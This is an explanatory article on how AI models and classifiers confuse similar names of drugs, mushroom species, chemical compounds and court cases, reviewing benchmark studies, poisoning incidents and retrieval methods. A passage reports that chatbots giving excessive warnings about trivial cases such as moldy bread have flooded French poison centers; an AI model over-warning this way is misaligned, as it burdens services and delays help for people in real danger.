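The models did better on all three types, and newer ones would probably do even better, but the lead in the first row is small. Grok-4 answered 48 of the 51 questions correctly, and the principal pharmacists, of whom there were only three, averaged 46. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for Grok-4's accuracy runs from about 84% to 98%. On the full set of 1,150 questions of this type, which the pharmacists did not take, Grok-4 scored 85.7% and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 88.1%.

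The written answers are closest to real work, because the pharmacist or model had to find the problem in a prescription and suggest what to do about it. Pharmacists and models both did poorly, but the scoring was harsh, since an answer that named the wrong type of error got no points. Pharmacists at work can also look things up and call the doctor.

None of the 14 kinds of error is a confusion of names. The closest is a drug that doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, which is how a mix-up between hydralazine and hydroxyzine would often appear on a prescription. A model that spots such mismatches well could catch people's mix-ups, as the hospital alerts did, perhaps with fewer false alarms. That would be a benefit even if the model occasionally confused two drugs itself. The test can't show whether this benefit would outweigh the model's own confusions, because it didn't specifically test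 pairs of drugs with similar names.

### What a high average can hide

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 10 of them ask about drugs whose names are easily confused with another drug's. A model that gets all 10 wrong and 95% of the others right scores about 94%. A model that gets all 10 right and 95% of the others right scores about 95%. Failing every question about these drugs therefore lowers the overall score by only one percentage point.

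The usual scoring method also treats all errors alike. A model loses the same one point for naming the wrong drug as for recommending that a drug be taken before meals instead of after.

Small tests are likely to miss rare errors. If the true rate of swaps is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − r)^n. A tester who sees none can be 95% confident only that r is below about 3/n. For 51 questions, that limit is about 6%. To show that a model swaps drugs less than once in a thousand answers, roughly the rate at which the pharmacies gave out the wrong drug, a tester would need about 3,000 questions with no swaps. Those questions would have to cover many different pairs rather than repeat a few, because a model that handles one pair correctly may fail on another.

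A model that confuses two drugs may do so for everyone who asks about one of them, in every clinic that uses the same product, whereas a pharmacist's confusion affects the patients of one pharmacy, and colleagues may not share it. An error rate averaged over many drugs would hide the high risk to patients who take the affected drug.

How much harm results depends on what happens after the swap:

expected injuries = answers × swap rate × share nobody catches × share of uncaught swaps that injure

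A more accurate model can do more harm if clinicians check it less. As an invented example, suppose a model swaps drugs in 1,000 of a million answers. If clinicians catch 90% of the swaps and one in 20 of the rest injures someone, there are 5 injuries. Suppose a better model makes only a third as many swaps, but clinicians trust it more and catch only half. About 167 swaps then get through instead of 100, and the injuries rise to about 8. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors a clinician would catch before signing a note, but they suspect that fluent, plausible mistakes are the easiest to miss. For example, a reader who sees "cetirizine" in a note has no sign that the doctor said "Cetraben".

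## Species names and identification in the field

The true morel, *Morchella esculenta*, is good to eat once cooked, but the false morel, *Gyromitra esculenta*, can kill someone who eats it raw or badly prepared. The two mushrooms look somewhat alike, and they share an epithet that means "edible". If someone photographs a false morel and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to eat, three errors can lead the chatbot to answer "yes".

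| Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Picture error | The model mistakes the false morel's brain-like folds for the honeycomb pits of a true morel. |
| Naming error | The model recognizes a false morel but calls it *Morchella esculenta*. |
| Property error | The model correctly names *Gyromitra esculenta* but describes it as edible. |

The user can't tell these errors apart, but the errors need different remedies. A clearer photo might prevent a picture error but wouldn't prevent a property error. Only naming and property errors are confusions between names. A picture error is more like a speech recognizer mishearing "Cetraben", because the model makes the mistake before any name is involved.

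A tester can separate the errors by changing the question. If the model calls *Gyromitra esculenta* edible when given only the name, it has made a property error. If it names the mushroom correctly from a written description but not from the photo, the photo probably caused the error.

### Why species names are easy to confuse

A model can infer much about a species from its genus name, but not whether the species is safe to eat. *Amanita caesarea*, or Caesar's mushroom, is a delicacy in Italy, while *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap, destroys the liver. A model that relied on the genus as it might rely on the suffix "-cillin" in a drug name would describe the shape of both mushrooms fairly well but could get their toxicity badly wrong.

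A repeated epithet such as *esculenta* can also mislead models, because they can often work out what an epithet means. *Esculenta* means "edible", which would mislead a model about *Gyromitra esculenta*, a poisonous mushroom. In *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature*, Inoshita, Sugeno and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the epithets of 1,000 spiders into six categories of origin, such as appearance, geography and people's names. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on average, but this overstates its skill, since most epithets don't belong in any given category and "no" is usually the right answer.

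Common names are less orderly than scientific names. *CrypticBio* (Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren, 2025) compiled names for about 67,000 species and found that roughly 30% had two or more English names, while 15% had none. *Perisoreus canadensis* is the Canada jay in Canada and the gray jay in the United States. It is more dangerous when several species share a common name. "Hemlock" can mean a deadly herb or a harmless conifer. "Meadow saffron" is the poisonous *Colchicum autumnale*, not the crocus that yields the spice.

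Scientific names also change. Biologists move a species to another genus when they revise their view of its relatives, but older texts keep the old name. A poisonous, faintly glowing mushroom from East Asia began as *Pleurotus japonicus*, then became *Lampteromyces japonicus*, and is now *Omphalotus japonicus*. It resembles the edible oyster mushrooms, which belong to the genus *Pleurotus*. A model that failed to connect the three names would be splitting one species into several, and could miss a warning published under one of them. It could also confuse the species with oyster mushrooms and infer from the name *Pleurotus* that it is edible.

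A list of old and new names can solve the confusion caused by renaming a species, but it can't fully solve the confusion caused by dividing one. North American mycologists once called nearly all their "chicken of the woods" *Laetiporus sulphureus*. They have since separated it into several species, so an older passage about *Laetiporus sulphureus* could describe any of them.

There is little evidence on how models handle renamed species. *IchthyoNoma* (2026) tested image classifiers, programs that pick a label for a photo, on freshwater fish from Bangladesh. The most accurate, BioCLIP2, gave different answers when researchers replaced a fish's scientific name with a synonym. A multilingual classifier did no better than chance when given only the fishes' Bengali names. These results may not apply to chatbots, whose training text may link a species' old name to its new one.

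### What models know about a named species

Testers can look for property errors by giving a model a name without a photo. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, Uryu (2025) did this for 21,955 species on the Red List, an international inventory of extinction risk. Uryu tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B in August 2025.

In one task, the models chose each species' taxonomic group from several options, at levels from kingdom down to family (a group of related genera). The wrong options came either from related groups or from random ones. In another task, the models gave each species' Red List category, such as "vulnerable" or "endangered".

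| Task | Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, random wrong options | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Classification, related wrong options | 91.8 | 96.9 |
| Red List category | 27.2 | 42.8 |

Related options raised the average error rate from 2.0% to 8.2%. The drug test by Mo and colleagues used unrelated options, so it could not have revealed this effect. Fungi had the lowest classification score of the main groups, 87.5% compared with 95.6% for vertebrates, perhaps because the models' training data contains less about fungi.

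Even a perfect classification score would be weak evidence that a model can distinguish species within a genus. Caesar's mushroom and the death cap belong to the same family, so a model that could not tell them apart could still place both in the correct family.

The Red List task did require facts about individual species, and the models did badly. A program that always gave the most common category would have scored 32.2%, more than the models' average. (The paper mistakenly describes 27.2% as exceeding this baseline.) Wrong answers were typically about one category away from the right one. For example, the models rated endangered species as merely vulnerable 2,862 times.

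These errors may not come from confusing one species with another. Uryu did not check whether a wrong conservation category belonged to a related species, and some answers may have been correct before the species' latest assessment. Edibility changes much less often than conservation status and is probably mentioned in more of the text about a mushroom, so models may get it right more often.

Uryu also tested the models on threats to each species, but those results contradict one another. About 90% of answers included at least one real threat, and the models listed an average of 1.7 false ones. These figures imply that well over a quarter of the listed threats were real, but the paper gives the share as 4.2%.

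### Telling look-alikes apart

*CrypticBio* is a collection of 166 million photos built to study species that people confuse by sight. Manolache and colleagues took its roughly 52,000 groups of look-alikes from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify each other's photos. When volunteers correct an identification from one species to another, the site records the two as easily confused. Like ISMP's list of drug names, these groups reflect only human mistakes, and they may also leave out look-alikes that people rarely photograph.

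The researchers tested four classifiers. Each turns a photo and every candidate name into vectors, then picks the name whose vector is most similar to the photo's. One test used seven common species and their look-alikes, with 100 recent photos of each species. The fungi were the fly agaric, *Amanita muscaria*, and mushrooms that people mistake for it. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications with and without location information for the photos.

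| Classifier | Fungi, photo only | Fungi, with location | All seven groups, photo only | All seven groups, with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 49.7 | not tested | 45.7 | not tested |
| TaxaBind | 52.5 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| BioTrove-CLIP, based on BioCLIP | 72.7 | 76.3 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| BioTrove-CLIP, based on an OpenAI model | 74.5 | 76.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 |

In the best result for fungi, nearly one photo in four still got the wrong name. Location helped a little, as one would expect when look-alikes live in different regions, but it isn't dependable. On a small group of endangered grassland mushrooms, it lowered one classifier's accuracy from 50.7% to 45.0%.

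A deadly confusion counts the same as a harmless one in the scores, so they don't measure danger. They also combine picture errors, where the photo's vector lacks the distinguishing detail, with naming errors, where the vector for the right name is in the wrong place.

### The same photo under a different name

Researchers can isolate naming errors by keeping the photo fixed and changing only the words. Li and Zhang (2026) did this in *Beyond Naming Accuracy* with BioCLIP2 and a newer, related model, BioCLIP 2.5 Huge. Each model classified thousands of camera-trap photos using a list of 154 animals, with common names in one run and scientific names in another.

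BioCLIP2 was almost equally accurate with both, at 34.97% and 34.94%, but it chose a different animal with each for more than half of the pictures.

| Result with the two kinds of name | Share of pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Both led to the right animal | 27.75 |
| Only the common name led to the right animal | 7.22 |
| Only the scientific name led to the right animal | 7.19 |
| Both led to the same wrong animal | 19.36 |
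| They led to two different wrong animals | 38.48 |

For about 14% of the photos, one kind of name led to the right animal and the other to a wrong one. The photo alone can't explain those errors, because it was the same both times.

The newer classifier was more accurate and changed its answer less often, on 37.5% of the pictures. Neither kind of name is better in general. On a separate collection of rare species, scientific names raised both classifiers' accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

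Changing one animal's name can also affect how a model identifies pictures of other animals. When the researchers replaced "gray four-eyed opossum" with its scientific name and left the other 153 names alone, BioCLIP2 changed its answer on 5.74% of the pictures, none of which was labeled as that opossum. The scientific name matched pictures of other species differently than the common name had.

The wording around the name also affected the classifiers' answers. Li and Zhang compared four ordinary phrasings, such as "a photo of a" and "a photograph of a", on 5,487 new pictures. Switching from one phrasing to another changed the animal BioCLIP2 chose in 25% of comparisons on average, and the animal the newer classifier chose in 33%. With 80 phrasings, some of which described toys or paintings, the figures were 58% and 50%, so the newer classifier looked more consistent. A developer who tests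 an app with a few phrasings could easily misjudge its reliability.

An app could use this instability by trying both kinds of name and treating disagreement as a sign of doubt. BioCLIP2 was right about 59% of the time when the two answers agreed, compared with 35% overall, according to the figures in the table. This check would help a biologist sort wildlife pictures, but it isn't reliable enough for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

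These were difficult pictures, and no expert had checked the labels. Chatbots also don't choose from a fixed list of names, so the exact rates won't carry over to them. But the experiment shows that a name can change an identification even when the picture stays the same.

### Mushrooms and poisonous plants

In the best-known test of phone apps on mushrooms, now several years old, Hodgson and colleagues (2023) gave three apps photos of 78 specimens from Australia. The best app identified 49%, and the other two identified 35% each. Success rates on death caps ranged from 27% to 67%. Apps have probably improved since then, but neither the Red List test nor the classifier studies measured how often a current chatbot calls a poisonous mushroom edible.

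In *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, 张 and 胡 (2026) explain that AI tools for identifying mushrooms generally find the labeled photos that most resemble the user's picture, then look up whether the species on the label is poisonous. The tools don't check the mushroom itself for poison, so any error in the name carries over to the advice.

A photo may also leave out the parts that distinguish one species from another. In the same report, the mushroom specialist Wang Shouxian compares a deadly white amanita with white termite mushrooms, which are edible. The amanita has a ring around its stem and a cup at its base. The termite mushroom has neither, but it has a long root-like stalk that runs down to an insect nest. A picture of the cap from above shows none of these features, and someone who snaps the stem at ground level leaves the cup in the ground.

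In the summer of 2026, a family from Wuhan, in central China, ate wild mushrooms after checking them with an AI tool. According to *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), an article from the *People's Daily* health service (人民日报健康客户端), the parents said they had picked mushrooms for years and used the tool only as a precaution. The tool gave no warning, and all three fell ill. The child survived but needed intensive care after liver enzymes in her blood rose to more than 100 times the normal level.

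新浪网's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口放心吃下剧毒蘑菇！* (2026) gives a stronger version, in which the tool answered "non-toxic". It adds that the mushrooms looked like termite mushrooms, which makes a picture error likely, but nobody can rule out the other two errors without the photo and the tool's full answer. 张 and 胡 describe a very similar poisoning of a family of three in Guizhou that July, which may be the same case.

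Other claims about AI and poisonings are weaker. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports that French poisoning specialists suspect AI identification contributed to a rise in cases that autumn. Weather that brings more mushrooms and more pickers can also increase cases, so a rise alone doesn't show that AI played a part. The evidence is firmer for 2020. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government attributed some of that year's mix-ups to identification apps.

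Health authorities have responded with similar advice. ANSES, France's food and health safety agency, told mushroom pickers in 2024 to avoid identification apps and have a specialist check any doubtful find, according to *Une hausse inquiétante des intoxications aux champignons* in Le Quotidien du pharmacien. Health authorities in southwestern France told people in November 2026 not to use the apps at all, according to Leduc's *Cueillette de champignons* (2026). Food-safety officials in Sichuan warned in July 2026 that AI tools were unlikely to identify mushrooms accurately and that even local people made mistakes.

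### What a safe answer contains

A tool that names the most likely species can be right most of the time and still give deadly advice. Suppose a mushroom has a 95% chance of being a termite mushroom and a 5% chance of being a deadly amanita. The tool would name it a termite mushroom, but if 20 people ate mushrooms with those odds, one of them would probably be poisoned. Advice about eating a mushroom should therefore depend on the most dangerous plausible species.

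Under the scoring rule from the discussion of guessing, if eating a good mushroom earns 1 point and eating a deadly one loses 10,000, a tool should call a mushroom safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds about 99.99%. A person who eats 20 finds, each with a 99% chance of being safe, has an 18% chance of eating at least one poisonous mushroom.

No photo can justify that much confidence. When two candidates differ in toxicity, a safe answer would

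- give the scientific names of both and state plainly that one is poisonous
- explain that the photo can't rule out the poisonous one
- tell the user not to eat it, and to take the whole specimen, including the base, to a specialist.

The answer can also mention features that separate the candidates, but only as reasons for caution. A ring and a cup at the base are good reasons to reject a supposed termite mushroom. Their absence doesn't show that it's safe, because the ring may have fallen off and the cup may still be in the ground. People who gather wild garlic sometimes pick the poisonous leaves of lily of the valley or meadow saffron by mistake. The lack of a garlic smell is a warning, but the smell doesn't prove that a leaf is safe, because it may have come from the picker's hands.

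If the user has already eaten the mushroom, its identity matters less than getting help quickly. Deng Youping, a doctor at the hospital that treated the Wuhan child, explains in the *People's Daily* article that the poison in deadly amanitas usually causes no symptoms for 6 to 12 hours. Vomiting and diarrhea follow, and then the patient may seem to recover for a day or two while the liver is failing. A chatbot should send the user to a poison center or hospital at once, even if the user feels well, and suggest taking along any leftover mushroom. It should also explain that cooking does not destroy the poison.

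Constant warnings also do harm. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people, worried by AI answers to questions such as whether eating mold is serious, have overloaded the phone lines of French poison centers since the summer. Jonniaux's *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (2026) reports that some centers' workload has doubled since Google introduced AI summaries in France, often because of trivial cases. Those calls can delay help for someone who has eaten a death cap. A chatbot should send people to a poison center when they may have swallowed something dangerous, and reassure someone who has eaten a little moldy bread and feels fine.

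## Chemical compounds and court cases

In chemistry and law, unlike in most fields, an exact identifier establishes what a name refers to. A compound has a molecular structure and a published court decision has a citation, so anyone with the right database can check an answer. But a small error in an identifier often produces another valid identifier. *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage, has the citation 388 U.S. 1 because it starts on page 1 of volume 388 of the *United States Reports*. Changing one digit gives 387 U.S. 1, the citation for *In re Gault*, a decision from the same year about the rights of children in juvenile court.

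### One character, another compound

Sodium nitrite and sodium nitrate differ by one letter in their names and one oxygen atom in their formulas, NaNO₂ and NaNO₃. Meat producers use both for curing, but nitrite is considerably more toxic because it directly reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen. In pairs of salts like these, "-ite" marks the one with fewer oxygen atoms and "-ate" the one with more, as in sulfite and sulfate. Unlike a drug's class affix, which groups it with related drugs, this ending distinguishes the two salts, so a model that has learned the rule could use it to avoid confusing them. But texts about cured meat, fertilizer and drinking water often discuss both salts together, which gives a model many chances to associate them.

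A single position number can matter just as much. Hexane-2,5-dione and hexane-2,4-dione are both chains of six carbon atoms, two of which have an oxygen atom attached, and the numbers show which two. The body converts the solvent hexane into hexane-2,5-dione, which is the main cause of hexane's damage to nerves. The spacing of its oxygens lets it react with proteins to form a ring. In hexane-2,4-dione the oxygens are one carbon closer together, so it can't form that ring and doesn't cause the same damage. A model that wrote 4 instead of 5 would be naming a different substance, though a reader might take it for a typing error.

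Some molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, which chemists label (R) and (S). *MolErr2Fix* (2025), a catalog of mistakes in descriptions of molecules, includes a single-letter swap error in which a description called a structure the (R) form of lipoic acid when it was the (S) form. The (R) form is the one that occurs in nature.

### Writing a structure as text

Chemists can avoid names by writing a compound's structure as a line of text. In SMILES, the most common notation for this, letters stand for atoms, "=" stands for a double bond and parentheses enclose a branch. The writer leaves out most hydrogen atoms. Hexane-2,5-dione is CC(=O)CCC(=O)C, and hexane-2,4-dione is CC(=O)CC(=O)CC. The two strings differ only in the position of one C, which moves from the middle to the end.

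One molecule can also have many SMILES strings, because the writer can start from any atom. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO, OCC or C(O)C. Chemistry software can convert all of these to one standard form, but a language model receives whichever string the user typed.

The tokenizer then cuts the string, and the chemistry doesn't determine where. In *Where to Cut, How Deep* (July 2026), Heidenreich compared two common ways of building a tokenizer for SMILES. Byte-pair encoding starts with single symbols and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often. Unigram-LM starts with a large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful. In each of 22 setups, Heidenreich trained both on the same molecules, with the same basic symbols and target vocabulary size. Both methods learned at most 16% of the longer pieces that either one learned. Unigram-LM also cut new molecules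 into 29 to 41% more tokens than byte-pair encoding did. The methods differed mostly in how finely they cut, since for 80 to 99% of molecules, Unigram-LM made every cut that byte-pair encoding made.

Heidenreich trained no language models, so the study doesn't show whether either method leads to fewer mistakes. The evidence from drug names gives little reason to assume that awkward cuts alone cause mix-ups. Whether the notation gives the relevant information explicitly may matter more. *Molecular Strings for LLM Reasoning* (Nam, Sun and Jung, 2026) tested a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the handedness of molecules. The model answered over 90% of the questions correctly when given systematic names, but fewer than half when given SMILES. A systematic name contains the "R" or "S" label, whereas in SMILES the model has to work it out from a marker and the order of the surrounding atoms.

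### From names to structures

Until recently, general-purpose models were poor at converting chemical names to structures. *Chem-R* (2025) reports that GPT-4o converted 2% of systematic names into the correct SMILES string, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33%, and STOUT, a program built for the task, 70%.

In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) ran a larger test on GPT-5. They used 9,201 molecules that the public database PubChem had added after the model's release, and gave GPT-5 no chemistry software. They tested names, SMILES and their own format, MolJSON, which lists every atom and bond.

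| Conversion | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Systematic name to SMILES | 43.7 |
| Systematic name to MolJSON | 71.0 |
| SMILES to systematic name | 43.5 |
| SMILES to MolJSON | 92.3 |

GPT-5 listed the atoms and bonds correctly for 71% of the names, so it must have interpreted at least that many correctly. Many of its SMILES errors therefore arose in writing the notation. When a model gives the structure of the wrong compound, it may likewise have identified the right one and written its structure incorrectly.

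Results for the same model vary widely between tests. *SpecMol* (2025) reports that GPT-5 named no more than 6% of structures correctly, compared with the 43.5% in the table. The two tests used different molecules, and Runcie and colleagues left out any whose handedness the model would have to specify, which probably made their test easier. But they ran GPT-5 on its "low" reasoning setting, so it might have done better with more reasoning.

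In an earlier study by the same group, *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) attached three halogen atoms, such as chlorine, to simple ring-shaped molecules and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to name the results. The model numbered the positions correctly at least 80% of the time for molecules with a single ring, but only about 20% of the time for those with two fused rings, which chemists number by more complicated rules. A wrong number can easily give the name of a different real compound.

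Models also have trouble with everyday names. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, common names such as "quinine". Depending on the model, 44.5 to 78.8% of the systematic names were correct, but only 29.4 to 56.6% of the SMILES strings were. These ranges are rough because the test had only 30 questions about structures. Most of the models did much better on questions about a compound's properties, and the reasoning models answered about 90% of these correctly. A model can therefore describe quinine accurately but give the structure of a different compound.

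### One molecule written two ways

The SMILES strings CCO and OCC both describe ethanol, and a model that doesn't realize this treats one compound as two. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. Accuracy ranged from 71.7% for Qwen3.5 Plus to 96.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also had the models write out intermediate steps and checked them with a program. On average, the models gave the right final answer 86.9% of the time but got every step right only 29.9% of the time. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 correct intermediate results, its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 100%, so its difficulty was in analyzing the strings rather than comparing them.

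The opposite task is to tell apart *isomers*, which contain the same atoms in different arrangements, like the two hexanediones. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested 16 models on this task in nine notations. CML, a format that lists atoms and bonds, was best or tied for best in 14 models, and MolJSON was in 13. The standard form of SMILES was never among the best. Systematic names did well on other tasks, and were best or tied for best in all 16 models at matching a molecule to a description in words. A chemist who wants a model to distinguish two similar molecules would therefore do well to supply more than a SMILES string.

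A model may recognize a molecule without connecting it to what it has learned about the drug. In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven open models about 896 approved drugs, identifying each by its common name, systematic name or SMILES string. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three of the models on two of the questions: what condition the drug treats, and whether it contains a benzene ring (a common ring of six carbon atoms).

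| Model | Condition, from common name | Condition, from SMILES | Benzene ring, from common name | Benzene ring, from SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5 | 0.9 | 71.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 1.2 | 65.5 | 90.4 |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8 | 2.1 | 76.7 | 94.6 |

ChemDFM, a model with extra training in chemistry, could name 62 of the drugs from their SMILES strings. It correctly identified what 40.3% of those drugs treat when the question used the name, but only 3.2% when the question used the string. Adding the name to the string recovered nearly all of the missing answers. So did copying the model's internal state from the question with the name into the question with the string, which is good evidence that the model had stored the facts but could not retrieve them from the structure.

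Saadi and Wang then paired the SMILES string of one drug with the name of another. The models' answers about the condition mostly followed the name, while their answers about the benzene ring followed the structure. A user who made such a mistake could receive, without any warning, a description that combined two drugs. When the researchers asked five of the models whether a name matched a structure, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1% of wrong names that belonged to drugs with similar structures. They were better at rejecting the names of drugs of a very different size.

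These were open models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may do much better. The drugs were similar in structure, not in the spelling of their names. Still, the experiment shows that an exact identifier protects against a mix-up only if the model, or a program working with it, compares the identifier with the name.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known case of harm involving a chatbot and two similar chemicals probably wasn't a confusion between them. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

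Within a day of being admitted, he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in the hospital.

Chloride and bromide could plausibly be confused, since their names share an ending and chlorine and bromine are neighbors in the periodic table with similar chemistry. But the man had read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide can replace chloride, which his doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. That statement is not a swap error, because it treats the two as different substances and is true in some settings. ChatGPT would have made a swap error if it had called bromide a normal part of the diet, which is a property of chloride.

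The doctors didn't have access to the man's conversation, so they could not rule this out. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This supports the view that the advice was given without regard to context. Checking which compound sodium bromide was would not have helped, because the man bought and ate the compound he had read about. He needed to be asked what he planned to do with it.

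The hospital's standard test for chloride also responds to bromide, so it showed a falsely high chloride level in a man who had been trying to avoid chloride. That reading didn't fit his other results, which helped the doctors find the cause.

When Live Science questioned OpenAI for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, the company pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness. Newer chatbots seem to handle the diet question better. In October 2026, Illingworth put it to four of them for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, and none repeated the mistake. A trial this small can't show how often they would repeat it.

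### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

A chatbot can cite a court case that doesn't exist, or cite a real one but get its court, citation or *holding* (the legal ruling that decided it) wrong. A misdescribed case is more likely to involve a mix-up than an invented one, which is like the invented drug "dimicillin". If a model stated that *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* established a citizen's right to challenge his detention, it would be giving *Hamdan* the holding of *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*. A lawyer who looked up the citation would find a real Supreme Court decision about a detainee and might not read far enough to notice the error.

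Early chatbots often made both kinds of error. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models about randomly chosen US federal cases. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as which court had decided the case, to ones about its holding. Error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on those from the lowest federal courts, as one would expect if their training data contained less about the more obscure cases. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

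Legal publishers then built research tools that search a library of real cases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested three of them, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, on about 200 questions. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that didn't support their answer, 17 to 33% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites that range, but the tests date from 2024 and the products have changed since. Access to real cases helps a tool avoid inventing one, but the tool can still misstate what a real court held, as happened in some of the tests.

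No published example seems to show clearly that a model gave one real decision the holding of another with a similar name. The closest well-documented example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in which a passenger claimed a serving cart injured his knee on a flight. In 2023, his lawyers filed a brief that relied on ChatGPT and cited several nonexistent decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The brief also cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*.

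*Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real case, but the Supreme Court decided it in 1996. It concerned the damages that relatives could claim after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and it appears in volume 516 of a different series, the *United States Reports*. The page the brief cited belongs to an unrelated lawsuit by the Miccosukee Tribe of Florida. Searches for the name and the citation would therefore have found two different real cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

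The matching volume number suggests that ChatGPT combined part of the real citation with details typical of an appeals court decision, though the match could be a coincidence. Either way, it attached a real name to the wrong court, year and citation. This error is more like the partly correct references to scientific papers that Niimi collected than like a swap between *Hamdi* and *Hamdan*.

### Counting the cases that reach a judge

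Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such errors, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically fake citations. An allegation from the other side is not enough, though he makes some exceptions when a judge suspected AI but could not confirm it.

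The list has grown quickly. The two 2025 counts in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the June 2026 count from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the October count from Vaquill, a legal software company.

| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
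|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 decisions, 1,492 came from the United States. The list grew faster in 2026 than in late 2025, but the pace held steady at about five decisions a day through October. This pace doesn't show whether the models' error rate changed, because more lawyers and people representing themselves may be using AI, models may be getting more accurate, and courts may be getting better at catching mistakes.

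The list is also a poor guide to how often models confuse real cases. An opposing lawyer can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that its holding was misstated. To recognize a mix-up, they also have to know the similarly named case that the holding came from. Courts have little reason to look for that other case, since a lawyer who misstates the law is at fault whatever caused the model's error. A researcher could take the decisions in which a court found that someone had misdescribed a real case, and check whether each description fits another case with a similar name.

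## Does looking the name up prevent the error?

A model with an accurate page about hydralazine in its prompt doesn't have to remember what the drug treats. Retrieval, which fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question, could therefore help whichever of the four explanations is right. The page supplies facts that the training text lacked, and it is more reliable than the spelling of the name or a blurred memory. Users can also add retrieval to almost any model, whereas self-distillation and contrastive decoding need access to the model's parameters or probabilities.

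Giving a model the right text does help, as it did when Hu and colleagues gave models the profiles of both scientists. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) tested retrieval on Chinese medicines, whose names can mislead models about the ingredients. Without retrieval, the models did about as well as guessing when asked whether a list of ingredients matched a drug, because each tended to give the same yes-or-no answer to every question. With retrieval, a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B judged 82% of the lists correctly. It accepted every correct list but, judging by its scores, it also accepted about a third of the wrong ones.

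Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what hydralazine is used for, and the chatbot searches a library of drug pages. It can confuse hydralazine with hydroxyzine at four points. The search may fetch a page about hydroxyzine, or the ranking may put that page above the right one. The model may misread what it receives and apply a statement about one drug to the other. It may also have the right page and still answer from memory.

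### Searching by words and by vectors

The older way to search is to look for the words of the question. BM25, the standard method of this kind, gives rare words more weight and adds up the weights of the words that a passage contains. In simplified form:

weight of a word = log(number of passages / number of passages containing the word)

Suppose a library has a million passages, of which 100 contain "hydralazine" and 200,000 contain "used". With base-10 logarithms, "hydralazine" has a weight of 4 and "used" has a weight of 0.7. A passage about hydroxyzine scores nothing for the name, however similar the spelling. But exact matching misses a page that mentions only the brand name Apresoline, and if the user misspells "hydralazine", the search can't match the most important word in the question. Exact matching can also return a page that discusses both drugs, such as ISMP's notice about people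 confusing them.

In vector search, an *embedding model*, usually built from a language model, turns the question and every passage into vectors, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. This finds relevant passages that use different words from the question, such as "antihypertensive" for "blood pressure drug", but it can also return a page about an entity with a similar name. As a much simplified example, suppose a passage's score is the sum of how well it matches the drug and how well it matches the kind of question.

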